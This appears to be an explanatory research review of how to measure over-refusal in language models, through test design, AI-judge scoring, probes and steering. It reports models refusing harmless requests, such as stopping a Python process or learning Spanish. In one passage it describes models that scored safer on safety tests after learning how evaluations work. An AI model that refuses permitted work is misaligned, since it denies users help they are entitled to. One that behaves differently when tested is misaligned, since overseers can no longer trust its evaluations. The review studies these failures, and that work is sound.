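A model writes its reply one piece at a time, and each piece depends on those before it, so an early apology can lead it to refuse. Wang, Dravid and colleagues (2026) showed this in *Base Models Can Reason By Taking a Cue From Training Data* with Olmo-3-7B, a base model, which has had general training but no training as an assistant. They started its reply to each XSTest question with "I'm sorry" and let it continue. The model tended to refuse safe and unsafe requests alike, including one about stopping a Python process.

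The apology contains no information about the request, so its effect must come from what usually follows an apology in the training data. The model's internal states after this opening also moved closer to those produced by refusals in that data. Another experiment in the same paper shows that such a link can be arbitrary. For one stage of training, Wang and colleagues gave one copy of the model the original data and another copy the same data with every "okay" replaced by "chicken". With "Chicken" supplied as the opening, the first copy scored 2.4% on a set of maths problems and the second scored 37.2%.

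The tester should therefore never supply the start of a reply, and should avoid instructions that constrain how it begins, such as "answer yes or no first". Even then, the opening is partly random, and one unlucky choice can determine the whole response. Al Hasan and Biswas removed this randomness by always selecting the most likely next token. That makes a test easier to repeat, but a request the model would otherwise refuse four times in ten can then look the same as one it would never refuse.

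Sampling several replies to each request solves this problem, but it's no substitute for more requests. Suppose a model refuses 40% of the time on average, and its refusal rates for individual requests have a standard deviation of 30 points. With 55 requests, the standard error of the average is 6.6 points with one reply per request, 4.4 with ten and 4.1 with 500. The first ten replies give most of the benefit, because the remaining uncertainty comes mainly from having only 55 requests.

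Zhuang and Aranguri counted every response separately when they calculated the refusal rate for responses that didn't mention a test, and the margin of error was only 0.7 points. But when they compared responses prompt by prompt, the 32-point difference between responses that mentioned a capability test and those that mentioned a safety test had a 95% interval from 20 to 42 points.

### Items the model has already seen

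A test is contaminated when its items, or close copies of them, were in the model's training data. OpenAI worried about this when testing a different ability, computer security. GPT-6 Astra scored 100% on a published set of problems, and OpenAI then built a new set from 20 more recently disclosed flaws. Astra still did much better than its predecessor on the new set, so memory alone can't explain its advantage.

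Refusal tests are easy to contaminate. XSTest has been public since 2023, and its Python question appears in many papers alongside the correct response. A model that has learned to answer that question may still refuse a new one of the same kind. A tester can check for this by writing new questions by XSTest's method and comparing refusal rates. If the model refuses 1% of the old questions and 12% of the new ones, it may have learned the old ones, or the new ones may be harder. If an older model, trained before XSTest appeared, refuses both sets equally often, difficulty probably doesn't explain the gap.

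Contamination is a particular problem for a crossed design. A tester who takes the alarming questions from XSTest and writes plain versions to fill the missing cells will have old items in one column and new ones in the other. Any difference between the columns could then be due to the model's familiarity with the old items instead of the wording. All four cells need new items, even though reusing the published ones would take less work.

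New items don't remove the problem entirely, because a model can also learn how tests work in general. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* describes an experiment in which researchers trained models on invented documents about how evaluations are designed. The models then scored as safer on safety tests without ever mentioning that they were being tested.

### What to count as a refusal

The easiest scoring method is to search replies for phrases such as "I'm sorry" or "I can't". These invented replies to "How do I kill the weeds on my patio?" show how this method can misclassify them.

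| Reply | Phrase search | Careful reader |
|---|---|---|
| "I'm sorry they're back! Pour boiling water on them." | Refusal | Full answer |
| "A patio is a lovely place to spend a summer evening." | Answer | Refusal by evasion |
| "I can't recommend a weedkiller, but they pull up easily after rain." | Refusal | Partial answer |

A phrase search can also register a change in a model's wording as a change in how often it refuses. If a new version of the model stops apologising but declines just as often, its measured refusal rate will fall.

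People and AI judges can recognise all three replies, but they need more than two labels. *Do Language Models Know When They'll Refuse?* uses four: full refusal, partial refusal, partial compliance and full compliance. For its main analysis, it counts the first two as refusals and the last two as answers. Partial refusal and partial compliance are hard to tell apart, yet one counts as a refusal and the other as an answer, so a tester should publish the count for each label.

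Harmful requests are also hard to score because many recent models respond to them with safe help. OpenAI reports how well GPT-6 Astra "safely" completes unsafe requests, which a count of outright refusals would not measure. Suppose a model flatly refuses a harmful request that uses alarming words, but responds to a plainly worded version with general advice that leaves out the dangerous part. A yes-or-no label would probably record a lost refusal, even though the model withheld the dangerous part both times and the wording changed only how much else it offered. Judges should therefore record both whether each reply gives the dangerous part and whether it gives the user anything useful.

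### How far judges agree

Most researchers now use AI models to judge replies because people can't read hundreds of thousands of them. Al Hasan and Biswas had two models from different developers label every response in their audit as a refusal, a safe answer or an unsafe answer. The over-refusal rates based on the two judges' labels correlated at 0.990, but the harmful-compliance rates correlated at only 0.356.

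A high correlation alone would not show that the judges agreed on individual replies, because one could report exactly twice the other's rate for every model. Cohen's kappa measures agreement reply by reply and allows for luck:

κ = (p − c) / (1 − c)

Here p is the share of replies on which two judges agree, and c is the share on which they would agree by chance. If refusals are rare, c is high. Two judges who each label 5% of replies as refusals at random will agree 90.5% of the time, but their kappa will be 0. The audit's judges had a kappa of 0.847 for over-refusal. They also measured similar over-refusal rates, such as 8.61% and 8.71% for Llama-3.1-8B on one dataset.

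One judge gave a model a harmful compliance rate of 0.11% and the other gave the same model 1.12%, a tenfold difference that is large even for such low rates. They disagreed mostly about replies that gave indirect help or put a warning before an answer. The rarity of harmful answers may explain part of the low correlation, since small changes can shift a correlation a lot when most rates are close to zero.

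For the harmless requests in a refusal test, one good AI judge will probably give much the same result as another. For the harmful requests, the choice of judge can change the conclusion. A tester should therefore report the results from two judges separately and rely on a difference only if it appears under both. The harmful requests also test for the more serious error, which is answering a harmful request that sounds innocent.

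### When the scorer follows cues

Agreement between judges doesn't show that they are right, because they may share a bias. Many researchers score replies with safety classifiers, which learn from labelled examples much as refusing models do. Tasawong, Laosaengpha and colleagues (2025), in *Shortcut Learning in Safety*, found that these classifiers often rely too heavily on keywords associated with a label in training, and do much worse when the distribution of keywords changes. A crossed design changes that distribution on purpose, so a scorer that relies on keywords will fail on it.

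Classifiers can also react to the wording of refusals. *When Refusal Looks Safe* (Feng, Zang and colleagues, August 2026) examined the training data of some widely used classifiers. In one dataset, all 10,651 refusals of harmful prompts were labeled "unharmful". A classifier trained on it could learn to treat any reply with refusal wording as safe, whatever else the reply contains.

To test whether this had happened, Feng, Zang and colleagues added a refusal-like sentence to harmful replies and left the rest unchanged. At least one of three such sentences changed the verdict of WildGuard-7B, a model trained on that dataset, from harmful to unharmful on 37.72% of 282 harmful replies. At least one of three control sentences, such as a fact about France, did the same on 0.71%. Before the additions, WildGuard had correctly labeled only 67.38% of the replies as harmful, so the refusal-like sentences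 reversed more than half of its correct verdicts.

The same sentences made WildGuard relabel 51.52% of the replies as refusals, although the harmful content was still there, so all of those labels would be errors in a refusal test. Two classifiers trained on data with more varied safe replies changed their harm verdicts on only about 5% of the replies, close to their rates with the control sentences.

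This problem could affect Wang and colleagues' result with the apologetic opening, since they also used an automated classifier. Every reply in that condition began with "I'm sorry", and a classifier that reacts to apologies would count some as refusals regardless of what followed. The example replies in their paper suggest that the opening does affect the model, but the classifier may have inflated the measured effect.

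A biased scorer distorts the comparison most when its error rates differ between conditions. Suppose a model refuses 60% of requests whether the wording is plain or alarming, and the scorer recognises 95% of those refusals. If the scorer also mistakes 5% of answers to plain requests and 25% of answers to alarming ones for refusals, the measured refusal rates will be 59% and 67%, an 8-point difference caused entirely by scoring errors.

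One way to catch this is to show the scorer the same reply twice, once with the alarming request and once with the plain one, and check that its label stays the same. Human judges can have the same bias, so they should not know which condition a reply came from or what the tester hopes to find. When Zhuang and Aranguri checked their AI judge by hand, they hid its labels and the experimental condition from the person grading. The person and the AI judge agreed on whether a response mentioned a test for 90% of 40 responses, with a kappa of 0.80.

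### A short protocol

1. **Pre-register the running and scoring.** Besides the predictions, the plan should fix the system prompt, the reasoning setting, the number of replies per request, and the line between a refusal and an answer. Moving that line after seeing the replies can create or remove an effect.

2. **Write fresh items for every cell.** Keep them private until testing ends, and send each one both alone and within an ordinary conversation.

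3. **Hide the condition from the judges.** Shuffle the replies, remove the model's name, and give the judges one neutral description of the request for both wordings. A reply may still repeat an alarming word, so ask the human judges to guess the condition. If they guess much better than chance, the blinding has failed.

4. **Use at least two AI judges from different developers.** Run the same-reply check on each before the main test, and replace any judge whose labels follow the wording of the request.

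5. **Have people check a random sample from every cell.** Draw some replies that the AI judge called refusals and some that it called answers. The corrected refusal rate is m × a + (1 − m) × b, where m is the AI judge's refusal rate, a is the share of its refusals that people confirm, and b is the share of its answers that people relabel as refusals. In the example above, the judge reported 67% for alarming requests. People would confirm about 85% of those refusals and relabel about 9% of the answers, which brings the rate back to 60%. With 100 replies of each kind, the check itself has a standard error of about 2.6 points, so an effect of 2 or 3 points would need a larger sample.

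## Looking for harm inside the model

The tests so far judge a model by its replies. A reply can't show whether the model missed the harm in a request or detected it and answered anyway. Researchers who can run the model themselves can also examine its activations, the numbers it computes for each token, and try to answer three separate questions:

- Do the activations differ between harmful and harmless requests?
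- Does the difference reflect more than the words in the requests?
- Does the model use the difference when it decides whether to refuse?

It is easy to show that the activations differ, and tempting to assume the rest.

### Building a probe and a direction

A probe is a simple classifier trained on activations. The researcher runs a few hundred labelled requests through the model and records the activations at one layer and one position in the text, such as the last token. Each request becomes a list x of several thousand numbers. The usual probe is a logistic regression, which learns a weight for every number and computes a score:

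s = w · x + b

Here w · x is the sum of each number multiplied by its weight, and b is a constant. The estimated probability that the request is harmful is 1 / (1 + e^(−s)), so a score of s = 0 means 50%.

A mean-difference direction is simpler still. The researcher averages the activations over the harmful requests and over the harmless ones, subtracts one average from the other, and scales the result to length 1:

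v = (μ_harmful − μ_harmless) / ‖μ_harmful − μ_harmless‖

The score of a new request is v · x. Suppose the activations had only two numbers, averaging (4, 3) for harmful requests and (1, −1) for harmless ones. The difference is (3, 4), which has length 5, so v is (0.6, 0.8). The average harmful request scores 4.8 and the average harmless one scores −0.2. A new request with activations (2, 1) scores 2.0, just below the midpoint of 2.3, so it counts as harmless.

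A real activation has 4,096 numbers, so a probe trained on 450 requests can nearly always sort them perfectly, even if the labels are random. In that case it has memorised a pseudo-category, as the pigeons did with their randomly chosen pictures. Only the probe's score on requests left out of its training is worth reporting.

### Where harm and refusal appear

In a chat model's prompt, a few template tokens follow the user's instruction and mark where the model's turn begins. *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* (Zhao, Huang and colleagues, 2025) compares the activations at the end of the instruction with those at the end of the whole prompt in Llama 2, Llama 3 and Qwen2 models. The entire request is available to the model at both positions, so any difference between the activations comes from further processing.

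Zhao and colleagues first located two clusters of activations, one for harmful requests that the model refused and one for harmless requests that it answered. These clusters alone can't show whether the activations reflect harm or refusal, because the model refused all the harmful requests and none of the harmless ones. To separate the two, the researchers looked at the model's mistakes, the harmful requests it answered and the harmless requests it refused, and checked which cluster their activations were closer to.

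| Request | Nearer cluster at the end of the instruction | Nearer cluster at the end of the prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Harmless but refused | Harmless, answered | Harmful, refused |
| Harmful but answered | Harmful, refused | Harmless, answered |

At the end of the instruction, the mistakes grouped by harm, while at the end of the prompt they grouped by whether the model refused. The researchers also checked the other template tokens and the tokens just before them, but both kinds of mistake grouped by harm in all the models only at the end of the instruction.

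If this is right, a model that refuses to explain how to kill a Python process may have distinguished the request from a harmful one and refused it anyway. *Over-Refusal and Representation Subspaces* (2026) similarly reports that the harmless prompts a model refused lie among the clusters of prompts it answered.

Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that their interpretation could be wrong, because the activations at the end of the prompt might also reflect how harmful the model rates the request at that point. The model would then refuse some harmless requests because it had wrongly rated them as harmful. Clustering can't rule this out, so they used steering.

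The researchers computed a harmfulness direction from activations at the end of the instruction and a refusal direction from activations at the end of the prompt. In Llama 2, the two directions were nearly perpendicular, with a cosine of about 0.1. But adding either one to the activations made the models refuse harmless requests, so the researchers could not distinguish the directions by refusals alone. They needed a question that a model would answer one way if it detected harm and the opposite way if it was just refusing.

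They therefore asked the model whether a request could cause harm, instead of asking it to carry out the request. One prompt said that a user wanted to make a cake and told the model to answer "Certainly" if this could cause harm and "No" otherwise. Without steering, the model answered "No". Adding the harmfulness direction tended to switch the answer to "Certainly", while adding the refusal direction generally left it at "No".

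The switch to "Certainly" is good evidence that the harmfulness direction does more than trigger refusals. Adding this direction makes the model decline ordinary requests but agree here, so it can't just be making negative words or agreeable ones more likely. The evidence for the refusal direction is weaker. In Zhao and colleagues' slides, adding that direction also changes the answer about a plainly harmful request to "No". If it makes "No" more likely whatever the request, that would hide any change in the model's judgement. A fairer test would swap the meanings of the two answers in half of the trials.

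The inverted question also can't distinguish harm from the appearance of harm. If the direction represented "sounds dangerous", adding it should still make the model refuse ordinary requests and answer "Certainly" to the question about the cake.

### What probes learn from confounded data

Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *False Sense of Security*, examined what probes for harmful requests respond to. They trained probes on seven models from the Gemma, Llama and Qwen families, using one collection of harmful requests and one of harmless requests for each probe. Accuracy was above 98% on held-out requests from the same two collections but fell sharply on new collections, as these examples show.

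| Model | Harmful requests in training | Familiar collections | New harmless (Dolly) | New harmful (HarmBench) | New harmful (AdvBench) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | BeaverTailsEval | 99.5% | 86.0% | 29.0% | 41.7% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | ForbiddenQuestions | 99.4% | 94.2% | 7.5% | 15.2% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | BeaverTailsEval | 99.6% | 84.0% | 30.5% | 43.4% |
| Gemma-3-27B | ForbiddenQuestions | 99.4% | 89.8% | 0.0% | 1.2% |

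Guessing would have caught about half of the new harmful requests, and grammatical form is a likely reason the probe scored zero. The harmful training requests were mostly questions and the harmless ones mostly instructions, while HarmBench and AdvBench consist largely of instructions. A probe that had learned to treat questions as harmful would miss nearly all the harmful requests in those two datasets.

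Wang and colleagues then trained text-only baselines, which used counts of words and short phrases instead of activations. On the familiar collections, these baselines were 84% to 100% accurate, and usually above 95%. The probes' near-perfect scores there are therefore weak evidence that they detect anything beyond the words.

In a further experiment, GPT-4o kept the form of the harmful requests but replaced the dangerous content with something harmless, so that a request about making a bomb became one about making bread. The probes still flagged between 63% and 92% of these requests as harmful. They also flagged 40% to 80% of XSTest's safe but alarming-sounding questions. When GPT-4o rephrased the harmless versions, the probes classified at least 83% of them as harmless. Wang and colleagues conclude that the probes had learned phrasing and trigger words.

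That conclusion is about the probes, and the models may represent more than the probes learned. A probe trained on confounded data can learn the confound even when the activations contain a perfect signal of harm. Suppose two of a model's activations matter. One is 1 for harmful requests and 0 for harmless ones. The other is 3 for questions and 0 for instructions. If every harmful request in the training data is a question and every harmless one is an instruction, the average activations are (1, 3) for harmful requests and (0, 0) for harmless ones, and the mean-difference direction is about (0.32, 0.95).

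| Request | Activations | Score | Verdict (midpoint 1.58) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful question | (1, 3) | 3.16 | Harmful |
| Harmless question | (0, 3) | 2.85 | Harmful (wrong) |
| Harmful instruction | (1, 0) | 0.32 | Harmless (wrong) |
| Harmless instruction | (0, 0) | 0 | Harmless |

The direction misclassifies both new combinations because form moves the activations more than harm does. Training on all four combinations in equal numbers fixes this. The averages become (1, 1.5) and (0, 1.5), so their difference is (1, 0) and form no longer affects the score. The crossed design is therefore useful for training a probe as well as for testing refusals.

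Wang and colleagues also asked three of the models directly whether requests were safe. The models were right at least 96.5% of the time, which the researchers take as evidence that the models understand harm and the probes fail to detect it. This may be true, but the requests came from ordinary collections, where judging by the words also works well. Asking about the bread requests would have been a harder and more informative test.

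A probe can also appear to detect a concept that the network's activations don't contain. *Probing Classifiers are Unreliable for Concept Removal and Detection* (2022) describes one such network. The probe's accuracy was about 50% when the concept was unrelated to the network's task, and rose as the two became more correlated. *Probing the Probes* (2025) likewise found that probes often reach high accuracy while relying heavily on features that merely accompany a concept.

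An untrained model is a good control because it can't have learned what harm is. Maruyama and Pace (2026), in *Harmfulness directions in Olmo*, built mean-difference directions for seven kinds of harm at 39 points in the training of a 7-billion-parameter model. At the start, when the model was close to random, the directions already had AUCs of about 0.9. Different words produce different activations, which was enough to give these high AUCs. After an AI model reworded the test requests, the AUCs were between 0.6 and 0.8 early in training and rose unevenly as training continued.

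They also tried Wang and colleagues' altered requests. When the harmless requests kept the form of the harmful ones, AUC started at only 0.5 to 0.7 in the untrained model and tended to rise with training, which suggests the model was gradually learning something real. When the harmless requests were the rephrased versions, AUC was again high early in training, apparently because rephrasing had introduced a new difference in style. That difference may also explain part of the recovery that Wang and colleagues saw after rephrasing.

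A model may represent different kinds of harm along different directions. The seven directions in the Olmo model stayed distinct throughout training, with violence, drugs and financial crime close together and privacy violations furthest away. Zhao and colleagues also found that harmfulness directions varied more between categories than refusal directions did. A probe trained mainly on violence might therefore miss a privacy violation that the model represents as harmful.

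### Holding out whole types of prompt

*Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (Tsatsos, 2026) uses a better-controlled design. It trains probes on XSTest, where safe and unsafe questions share alarming words. Tsatsos merged XSTest's prompt types into eight groups, each combining safe questions with their unsafe contrasts, then trained on seven groups and tested on the eighth, rotating through all eight. A probe tested on questions about "killing" a computer process had therefore seen no questions of that type in training. Tsatsos also chose which layer to probe using only the training groups, since picking the layer that scored best on the test questions would inflate the score.

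The text-only baselines used the same split. The best baseline, which counted sequences of three to five characters, had an AUC of 0.728. Single words gave 0.679 and prompt length gave 0.508. The probes did better in each of the eight rotations for all four models.

In a second test, Tsatsos trained probes on all of XSTest and applied them to OR-Bench. The test compared 1,319 prompts from OR-Bench's hard subset, which sound harmful but are labelled harmless, with 655 prompts labelled toxic. The text-only baseline, also trained on XSTest, had an AUC of 0.640.

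| Model | XSTest: AUC of probe | XSTest: gain over text | OR-Bench: AUC of probe | OR-Bench: gain over text | Hard harmless prompts flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 0.878 | 0.15 | 0.747 | 0.11 | 29% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.908 | 0.18 | 0.669 | 0.03 | 35% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 0.899 | 0.17 | 0.702 | 0.06 | 42% |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 0.931 | 0.20 | 0.840 | 0.20 | 29% |

The gains on XSTest are good evidence that the activations contain information about harm that simple word counts miss. On OR-Bench, the gain for the largest model is as big as on XSTest, but the gain for Llama is small enough to be due to chance.

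The probes flagged at most 3% of ordinary instructions but 29% to 42% of the hard prompts labeled harmless. Tsatsos concludes that the probes respond partly to the appearance of harm. The true rate of false alarms is probably lower, because OR-Bench's hard subset is likely to contain some harmful prompts. If a quarter of the subset were harmful and a probe flagged 70% of those prompts, correct flags would account for about 18 of the 29 to 42 percentage points. Rechecking the labels would show how much of the problem lies with the probes.

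Thresholds did not carry over between the two collections. A threshold that caught 90% of XSTest's unsafe questions caught only 19% to 34% of OR-Bench's toxic prompts. A researcher who reports only the AUC will miss this failure, because the AUC doesn't depend on a threshold. But with accuracy alone, the researcher may mistake a badly placed threshold for missing information.

All four models were base models. Tsatsos then applied the same probes, unchanged, to the chat models built from them. The AUC on XSTest changed by between −0.006 and +0.027. New probes trained on the chat models scored only 0.02 to 0.05 higher than the original probes had on the base models. Most of what the probes detected was therefore present before the models learned to refuse. Refusal training doesn't have to create a distinction between harmful and harmless requests, but it may or may not tie refusals to the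 existing one. Tsatsos didn't measure refusals or steer the models, so the study can't show whether it did.

### Matched pairs

XSTest's unsafe contrasts keep an alarming word but often change the subject, for instance from computers to people. In *The Entanglement Wall*, Schwarz (2026) tested probes on 450 pairs, each containing a harmful request and a legitimate one on the same topic and in a similar form, such as deploying a malicious program and analysing one after an attack. Language models drafted the requests, and Schwarz reviewed and labelled every pair.

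The directions came from 100 harmful AdvBench requests and 100 ordinary instructions. They separated new AdvBench requests from XSTest's safe questions with AUCs of 0.996 to 0.999 across five models. On the main set of 70 matched pairs, the AUCs were 0.701 to 0.860.

Within a pair, however, the harmful request scored higher 83% to 93% of the time. Both results are possible because topic also affects the score. Suppose a harmful request about weapons scores 9 and its legitimate partner 8, while a harmful request about accounting scores 6 and its partner 5. The harmful request scores higher in both pairs, but no single threshold separates harmful from harmless, because the legitimate weapons request scores above the harmful accounting one. The AUC compares every harmful request with every harmless one, so in this example it is only 0.75.

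A threshold meant to catch 95% of harmful requests caught 94% to 100% of those in the 70 pairs, but it also flagged 69% to 99% of the legitimate ones. The same threshold flagged no more than 1.2% of XSTest's safe questions, far fewer than the 40% to 80% that Wang and colleagues found with other training data and thresholds. But a text-only classifier that counted characters flagged just 0.8% of them, probably because XSTest's short questions look little like AdvBench's instructions, so the probes' low rate isn't evidence that they responded to the questions' meaning.

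This casts some doubt on the clustering result too. According to Schwarz, Zhao and colleagues tested a detector on harmless XSTest questions that the models refused. If the clusters of mistakes also came largely from XSTest, the refused questions may have fallen near the harmless cluster partly because of their style. Repeating the analysis with matched pairs would show whether the separation between harm and refusal remains.

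The matched pairs give some evidence that the directions capture more than wording. Text-only classifiers trained on the same broad data fell from about 0.98 to between 0.535 and 0.567 on these pairs, lower than any of the directions. *Deep Minds and Shallow Probes* (2026) found that word-based classifiers do well on some safety benchmarks but much worse when test and training items don't share keywords, or when harmful and harmless items use matching words.

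Schwarz got much better results with a direction built from about 3,000 requests in 43 varied categories, after rescaling the activations to allow for their ordinary variation. For the three models tested, the new direction had AUCs of 0.945 to 0.974 and ordered all 70 pairs correctly, although no matched pairs were used to build it. The method and the data both changed, so we can't tell which change helped. But the result shows that the activations contained information that the first directions did not capture.

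That information can't be treated as purely about harm. Schwarz's text-only classifiers, trained on some of the matched pairs and tested on the others, reached an AUC of 0.955. Evidently the harmful and legitimate requests still differed in vocabulary, perhaps in verbs such as "deploy" and "analyse". An AI judge judged that the two requests shared a topic in 93% of pairs but a form in only 72%. A text-only baseline trained on the 43 categories would show how much of the better direction's success words alone could explain.

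### Easy and hard comparisons in other languages

The choice of harmless requests also affects a dispute about how models handle harmful requests in languages that are rare on the web. Aziz and colleagues found that a direction built from common languages still separates harmful from harmless requests in these languages. They concluded that models represent the harm in such requests but fail to act on it.

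A shift in scores could produce this. Suppose harmful requests average 5 and harmless ones 0 in English, and the model refuses above 2.5. If the averages in Swahili are 2 and −3, the two groups are still 5 points apart, but the model will answer most of the harmful requests. Moving the threshold should restore many refusals, and Aziz and colleagues found that it did. In Gemma, examples from one rare language helped a classifier about as much in other rare languages as in that one. In Llama, they helped much less.

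Balani and Panda (2026), in *Hard Negatives Reveal What Easy Negatives Hide*, object that this comparison was too easy, because the harmless requests looked nothing like the harmful ones. They trained probes on English prompts and tested them on machine translations into nine languages. The easy test compared AdvBench with ordinary instructions, and the hard test compared XSTest's unsafe and safe questions. These are some of the AUCs for Qwen2.5-7B:

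| Language | Easy test | Hard test |
|---|---|---|
| English | 1.000 | 0.997 |
| French | 1.000 | 0.993 |
| Hindi | 1.000 | 0.931 |
| Telugu | 0.998 | 0.791 |
| Swahili | 0.991 | 0.786 |
| Amharic | 0.977 | 0.561 |

The pattern was much the same in a second model, Aya Expanse. In Amharic, the probe did barely better than chance on the hard test, a weakness that did not show up at all on the easy test.

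The high scores in the table are less impressive than they look. Balani and Panda scored English by ordinary cross-validation, which puts near-copies of the test questions in the training data. Tsatsos held out whole types and got 0.88 to 0.93, though with different models. Every question in the other languages was also a translation of one the probe had trained on, so the French score may partly reflect recognition of familiar questions. That makes the poor results in Telugu, Swahili and Amharic more striking, because the probes failed even with this help. (The paper calls XSTest's 200 contrast prompts safe, but it used them as the harmful group, which is correct.)

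Translation may still explain part of the drop. Balani and Panda translated the prompts back into English and measured how closely they matched the originals. Telugu, Arabic and Vietnamese scored about the same, yet the AUC fell by 0.208 in Telugu, 0.039 in Arabic and 0.019 in Vietnamese. This check is sensible, but it can miss the most important errors. A word-for-word translation of "kill time" can return to English perfectly and still describe violence, or mean nothing, to a speaker of the other language. Native speakers would have to confirm that the safe questions remained safe.

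The number of tokens per word may also matter, since Telugu needs about eight tokens for each English word. With only nine languages, the data can't separate this effect from that of how common a language is. The two teams' conclusions are partly compatible. A weak signal of harm may be enough to separate harmful requests from recipes and to restore some refusals when the threshold moves, but too weak to tell killing a process from killing a person.

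### What steering adds

Pfungst confirmed his explanation of Hans by making the head movements on purpose. Steering is a similar test of whether a direction affects refusals or merely accompanies them. The usual formula is

h′ = h + α d v

where h is the original activation, v is the direction, and d is the average distance between harmful and harmless requests along v. With α = 1, the push moves a harmless request as far as the typical gap between the two groups.

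A probe can separate two sets of examples with a high AUC even if the model doesn't use what the probe reads. *What Can We Actually Steer?* (2025) tested 50 behaviours and found no meaningful relationship between how far apart a direction's two sets of examples were and how well steering worked.

Pushing a model's activations far enough in any direction disturbs its behavior, so researchers need to compare the effect of a chosen direction with that of random directions of the same length. Khindkar and Povarova (2026) made such a comparison with Gemma-2-9B in *Refusal Register is Causally Steerable*. They took the 250 internal features most specific to harmful prompts and set them to their usual values for such prompts while the model read harmless questions. The effect was real but modest. The model refused 8 of the 50 questions, in one case warning that learning Spanish could be dangerous.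 With equally large changes to random features, it refused none in 150 trials.

They also added the harm direction to ten requests for the model's own instructions, which it already refused. The model still mostly refused, but words and phrases about danger and harm rose from 2.6 to 10.4 per 100 tokens, compared with at most 2.2 for random directions. The direction evidently affects how the model words a refusal as well as whether it refuses. This could distort scoring, because Zhao and colleagues counted refusals of ordinary requests by searching for standard phrases, and steering could add such phrases to replies that still help the user.

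Random directions are a weak control, however. *SteerCheck* (2026) points out that a direction may beat them because it disrupts the model broadly or because of how the researcher built it. The paper tested a direction meant to make models less willing to flatter users. It used stricter controls, which matched the direction in how much they changed the model's other output instead of in length. The direction failed the strictest comparison with all three kinds of control. This result may not carry over to refusal directions, but they need the same test.

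For refusals, the most useful control is a direction built from a surface cue. Zhang and colleagues built one from alarming words, and adding it also made models refuse more. If a harmfulness direction has a larger effect than random ones, that effect might therefore come from the part it shares with alarming wording. The researcher could build a direction from harmless requests alone, by subtracting the average for plain wording from the average for alarming wording, and compare it with the harmfulness direction.

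Steering tests need harmless prompts for the same reason rewording tests do. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) found that refusals of harmful and harmless prompts rose together as steering strength increased. At high strength, directions from very different kinds of refusal had almost the same effect. The gap between the two refusal rates at moderate strength is more informative, so a researcher should report both rates at several strengths.

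Averages can also hide reversals. *The Sharp Directions Are Against You* (2026) cites earlier work in which steering moved behaviour the wrong way on 30% to 50% of inputs. If steering along a direction makes refusal more likely for 30 requests and less likely for 20, the average will rise, but that direction can hardly be the model's general signal of harm.

### Why refusals may not follow the harm

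A model can represent harm without basing its refusals on that representation, because training rewards only the reply, regardless of which cue produced it. The model still has the representation from general training and can use it to answer questions about danger.

The connection may also be partial. The harm signal might be too weak to trigger a refusal in Swahili, or a strong word cue might outweigh it when someone asks about killing a process. The developer may also have taught the model to help despite the danger, as with the betting tips. In each case, a probe could correctly detect harm, or its absence, and still fail to predict whether the model refuses.

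A crossed design could separate these possibilities inside the model. What follows is a proposal, not a report of an experiment. The researcher averages the activations in each of the four cells and calls the averages HA (harmful, alarming), HP (harmful, plain), SA (safe, alarming) and SP (safe, plain). The directions then come from the same arithmetic as the effects on refusal rates:

harm = (HA − SA + HP − SP) / 2

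wording = (HA − HP + SA − SP) / 2

The harm direction is built from requests balanced for wording, and the wording direction from requests balanced for harm. The researcher tests both on topics that weren't used to build them and compares them with a text-only baseline trained on the same requests. The researcher then steers the model on harmless, plainly worded requests, shifting its activations along each direction by the typical gap for that direction. If refusals track harm, steering along the harm direction should increase refusals much more than steering along the wording direction. If steering along the wording direction increases them as much or more, the model's refusals depend heavily on wording, even if a probe can accurately detect harm from its activations.

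The comparison fails if the two directions are nearly parallel, because pushing the activations along one also pushes them along the other. The researcher can subtract the part each direction shares with the other, but if little remains, the experiment can't separate their effects. The experiment also requires access to the activations, so only the developers can run it on models such as GPT-6.2 Astra and Claude Fable 5.2.
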